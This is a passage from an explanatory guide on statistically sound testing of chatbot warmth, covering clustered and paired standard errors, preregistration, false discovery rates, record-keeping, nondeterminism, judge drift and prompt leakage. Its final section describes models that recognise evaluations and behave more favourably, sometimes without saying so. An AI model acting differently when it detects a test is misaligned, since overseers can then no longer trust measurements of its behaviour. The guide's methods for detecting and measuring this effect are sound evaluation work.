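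The tester can estimate both variances from a trial run. The estimate of residual variance is the variance among the scores of replies to the same prompt, averaged over all prompts. The variance of the prompts' average scores overestimates the prompt variance, because chance also affects those averages. With five replies per prompt, the tester corrects for this by subtracting a fifth of the residual variance. In the example, the averages would have a variance of 0.232, so the estimated prompt variance would be 0.232 − 0.36/5 = 0.16.

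### Replies that come in clusters

A common mistake is to treat all 200 replies as independent. Their total variance is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, so this assumption gives a standard error of √(0.52/200), or 0.051, whatever the design. For ten prompts the correct figure is 0.133, so the error bars would be less than half as wide as they should be.

Replies to the same prompt form a *cluster*, because a prompt that invites sympathy, for example, tends to raise all of their scores. A *clustered standard error* accounts for this correlation. When every cluster has the same number of replies, the tester can average the scores for each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 40 averages, which again gives √(0.232/40) = 0.076.

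Clusters can be much larger than five. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. He found a standard error of 1.34 points when he clustered the questions by passage, and 0.44 when he ignored the passages. In a test of warmth, prompts from the same user's conversation would also form a cluster.

The formula doesn't include errors that affect every prompt. If a judge consistently prefers the new version's style, adding prompts makes the result more precise but no more accurate. Messing showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, using a single judge and a single wording. With 2,000 contests, intervals that should have contained the full panel's average verdict 95% of the time contained it only 78% of the time. With 100 contests, the intervals contained it more often because the smaller sample made them wider.

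### Comparing the versions prompt by prompt

The tester wants to know how much the two versions differ, and that difference is less certain than either version's average. If the versions had answered separate sets of 40 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.076² + 0.076²), or about 0.108.

Giving both versions the same prompts is better, because a prompt that invites sympathy will probably raise both scores. The tester subtracts the old version's average from the new one's for each prompt, and analyses the 40 differences. Suppose the effects of the prompts on the two versions have a correlation of 0.75. The variance of the prompt effects in the differences is then 2 × 0.16 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.08, and:

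SE = √(0.08/40 + 2 × 0.36/200) ≈ 0.075

This *paired comparison* reduces the standard error by about 30% without extra testing, and Miller recommends it wherever possible. *evalci* (2026) describes free software for paired and clustered comparisons, and warns that scores from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, or 0.15 points in this case. Combined with the smallest difference worth reporting, it leads to one of four conclusions:

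| New minus old | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.27 to 0.57 | Warmer by enough to matter |
| 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.45 | Warmer, but possibly by too little to matter |
| 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 | Undecided |
| 0.05 | −0.10 to 0.20 | No gain big enough to matter, so the claim fails |

The last two results would both count as "not significant", but only the last is evidence against the claim. An undecided result needs more prompts.

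The tester can check in advance whether the test is big enough. The test has an 80% chance of showing that a difference isn't zero if the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.21 points in this design. That is just below 0.25 points, the smallest difference that matters, so 40 prompts are enough. With ten prompts of 20 replies each, the detectable difference would be about 0.30 points, and the tester could easily miss a change that users would notice.

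### Deciding the analysis in advance

A tester with 400 replies and three judges can analyze the results in many ways. Leaving out the coding prompts, adjusting for length or dropping the strictest judge could each be reasonable, but a tester who tries them all can pick whichever gives the answer they hoped for. Messing cites a study of research that used language models to label data. The study found that deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

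*Preregistration* limits this freedom. The tester publishes a dated plan that names the main comparison, the smallest difference worth reporting, the rules for excluding replies and the exact calculation. Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a step-by-step version for AI evaluations in *PREP-Eval*. Medicine and psychology already use such plans, which Carro and colleagues say tend to reduce false positives. The tester can still change the plan but must record the change and the reason for it.

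The tester should state in the plan how they will handle reply length, because warmer models don't necessarily write longer replies. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models averaged 734 characters per reply, compared with 877 for the originals. In this example, the tester reports the unadjusted difference as the main result, because users read the replies at their actual length, and gives a length-adjusted figure beside it.

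The plan also needs a rule for testing many traits at once. If a tester compares two identical models on 30 traits with independent tests, each at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A headline such as "new version is more playful" could easily come from such a false alarm.

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 30 traits and a threshold of 0.05, a result would need a p-value below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the versions were really the same. The correction makes false alarms rare but misses many real differences.

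Ibrahim and colleagues instead corrected for the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the results a tester reports as real. In the usual method, the tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with 0.05 × k/m. The tester then counts every result as a finding, up to and including the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold.

Suppose five traits have p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.40. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three count as significant. Without a correction four would have counted, and with Bonferroni only one. Warmth needs no correction if it was the single main trait in the plan, but a change found in any other trait does.

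### What to record

Another person can repeat the test only if the tester records everything that could have affected the replies or their scores:

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | The exact dated name of each version, whether it ran through an app or an API, and whose servers ran it |
| System prompt | The full text, or a statement that there was none |
| Temperature | The value, any other sampling settings and the limit on reply length |
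| Reasoning | Whether it was on, and at what effort level |
| Language | The language of the prompts, the replies and the rubric |
| Tools | Anything the model could use, such as web search |
| Memory | Any stored memories or custom instructions in the account |
| Date | The date and time of each reply |
| Judges | Each judge's snapshot, settings, rubric and full instructions |
| Transcripts | Every prompt, reply and verdict, including refusals and errors |
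| Code and plan | The version of the code, the preregistered plan and every departure from it |

Few published results include enough detail for others to repeat them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to run the test again. Temperature was missing from 93.9%. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the developers gave none of these settings and the outside evaluators gave 16.6% of them on average.

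Only 16% of the benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The transcripts are the most valuable item on the list. Unlike a summary score, they let someone who doubts the judge score the same replies again, and someone who defines warmth differently apply another rubric.

The record also limits how broad the headline can be. For this example, an accurate headline might be "On 40 English prompts sent through the API in December 2026, the new snapshot scored 0.30 points higher for warmth on a scale from 0 to 5 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.45)." A headline such as "The new model is warmer" leaves out the language, the use of the API and the size of the difference.

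### Three ways to repeat the test

Others can check the result by rerunning the code, using new prompts or trying another method, each of which catches different mistakes.

Recalculating the result from the saved transcripts with the same code should give exactly the same numbers. If it doesn't, there is a mistake in the code or the record. Generating new replies to the same prompts will give slightly different numbers because of chance. Since the prompts are the same, only the residual variance matters, and the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.36/200) = 0.06. Two runs should differ by less than 0.17 points at least 95% of the time. A larger gap suggests that one of the models, the judges or the settings has changed.

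**Repeating the test with new prompts.** Another tester draws 40 new messages by the same rules to check whether the new version is warmer in general or only on the original 40 prompts. The result also depends on which prompts are drawn, so two properly run tests could differ by up to about 0.21 points. In an analysis of 22 models, NIST makes a similar distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent.

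**The remaining check is whether another method reaches the same conclusion.** If the rubric rewards the wrong thing, the other two checks will reproduce the mistake. The other method could be a blind comparison by people, or a questionnaire with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, although a model's self-descriptions are weaker evidence.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, measured warmth very differently. They used GPT-2, an old language model, to calculate how likely a reply would be after words such as "The friend said" and after words such as "The stranger said". The warmth score is based on the log ratio of the two probabilities, so text more typical of a friend scores higher.

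This measure has no rubric and shares few of a modern judge's biases, so agreement between the two would be good evidence. If they disagreed, the new version might be using chattier words without showing any more care, and human ratings would help settle the question.

Independent checks are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. They also compared 181 sets of results from more than one organisation, and in 51.9% of those sets the results differed by more than their 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

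### Models that vary or disappear

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a hosted model's output repeatable. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at that setting still produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with a small Llama model. Both models are old, but the cause isn't specific to them. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests a server is processing. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply then differs too.

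*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation had a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly any effect on tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that users often have no control over the hardware. A tester who collects several replies per prompt already counts this variation in the residual variance. Running an open model on a fixed machine reduces the variation, but testers can't do this with ChatGPT or Claude.

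Companies can change a hosted model without saying so. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends recording the model's version and the date, saving the raw outputs and using open models where possible. The tester can also send the same ten prompts every week and look for sudden shifts in the outputs, though random variation could hide a small change.

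A retired model is a more serious problem, because nobody can generate new replies from it. OpenAI was already rolling out its June update to paying users when Gangwar reported it, and free users were due to get it within a day. To compare the two versions in the app, a tester needed to have collected the old one's replies beforehand. Testers who follow a product should therefore regularly save its replies to a standard set of prompts, before any change is announced.

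If researchers save a model's replies, they can still make some comparisons after the model is retired. They can give the same prompts to a new version and have a current judge score the old and new replies together. But they can't try new prompts on the retired model or find out how it would have behaved in a longer conversation.

Without saved replies, a tester can only add up published differences. If version B scored 0.30 higher than A for warmth, and C later scored 0.20 higher than B, C should score about 0.50 higher than A. Errors also accumulate, so if each difference has a standard error of 0.075, their sum has a standard error of about 0.106. Adding the differences is valid only if both comparisons used the same definition of warmth and equally strict judges.

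### Judges that change

Judges are language models too, so companies update and retire them. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the scores that different companies' models gave to the same texts. In one analysis, 65.6% of the variation was related to which model did the scoring. If the judge has changed since last year, a difference between last year's scores and this year's could therefore come more from the judge than from the chatbots.

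One remedy is to have the old and new judges score the same saved replies. If the new judge gives 0.2 points more on average, the tester subtracts 0.2 from its scores. This would have dealt with only about half of the problem in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, where 33.4 percentage points of the variation came from some models giving consistently higher scores than others. The other 32.2 came from noise and disagreements about particular texts, which can't be fixed by subtracting the same amount from every score.

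When the judge changes, it is safer to have the new one score all the old replies again. Another option is to use an open model as the judge, since anyone can keep a copy. GPT-2 will give the same text essentially the same warmth score in ten years, but any faults in its scoring will also remain.

### Public prompts and private prompts

If the tester publishes the prompts, anyone can check them and repeat the test, but a developer can also train a model to answer them warmly. This can happen by accident, because companies may collect the prompts when they gather training data from the web. The new version could then score higher on the 40 prompts without being warmer anywhere else.

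Private prompts avoid this but require readers to trust the tester. NIST is starting a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. Readers may find a government agency easier to trust than an unknown tester. But prompts are no longer completely private once a tester sends them to a company's servers.

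As a compromise, the tester can publish half of the prompts, along with the rules for drawing more, and keep the other half private. The tester can also publish a *cryptographic hash* of the private half, a short code computed from the file. When the tester releases the private prompts, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has altered them. If the new version's advantage is much larger on the public half than on the private half, its developer may have trained on the public prompts. With 20 prompts in each half, though, anything short of a large gap could be due to chance.

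### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. This is a particular problem for measurements of manner, since models describe themselves more favourably when they can tell they are taking a personality questionnaire. The International Network advises testers to report any case where a model mentions being evaluated. It also warns that a model may notice the evaluation without mentioning it.

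Comparing two versions of a model cancels the effect of test detection only if both are equally good at detecting tests. If the new version detects tests more often and acts warmer when it does, the tester will measure a gain in warmth that ordinary users never see.

Using real users' messages removes many of the clues that a prompt is a test, such as unnaturally tidy wording or a request to pick an option from a list. The tester can also measure the effect of suspecting a test by adding a line such as "This is an evaluation of your tone" to a separate copy of each prompt. If the line hardly changes either version's warmth score, recognizing the test is unlikely to explain the difference between them. If it raises the new version's score by 0.3 points, a measured gain of 0.3 over the old version is much less convincing.
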